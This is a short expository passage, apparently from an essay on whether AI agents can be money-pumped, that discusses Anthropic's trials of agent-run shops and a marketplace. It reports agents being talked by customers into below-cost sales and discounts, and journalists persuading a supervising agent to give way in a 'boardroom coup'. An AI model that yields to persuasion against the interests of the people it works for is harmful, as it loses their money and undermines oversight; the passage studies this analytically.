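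Persuasion can also create inconsistency. If an agent sells a cube cheaply to a customer who tells a good story but still pays its supplier full price, it is trading the same item at two prices, and the supplier and customer share what it loses. The irrelevant remarks in the forecasting tests similarly changed the model's answers without adding useful information about the event. But an agent that sells below cost needs better judgement about whom to believe and what to charge, which it would not gain by making its preferences complete or transitive.

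Anthropic responded with more supervision in the second phase, adding a second agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though it calls the results mixed. The journalists overthrew this chief executive too, in what their report calls a boardroom coup.

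Anthropic has since tried a marketplace, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), an outside survey of the company's trials. A marketplace is a better place than a shop to look for money pumps, because an agent that both buys and sells can end up with something it owned before. To tell a money pump from a bad bargain, researchers would have to track the agent's holdings across a series of trades and check whether it had paid to return to its original holdings.
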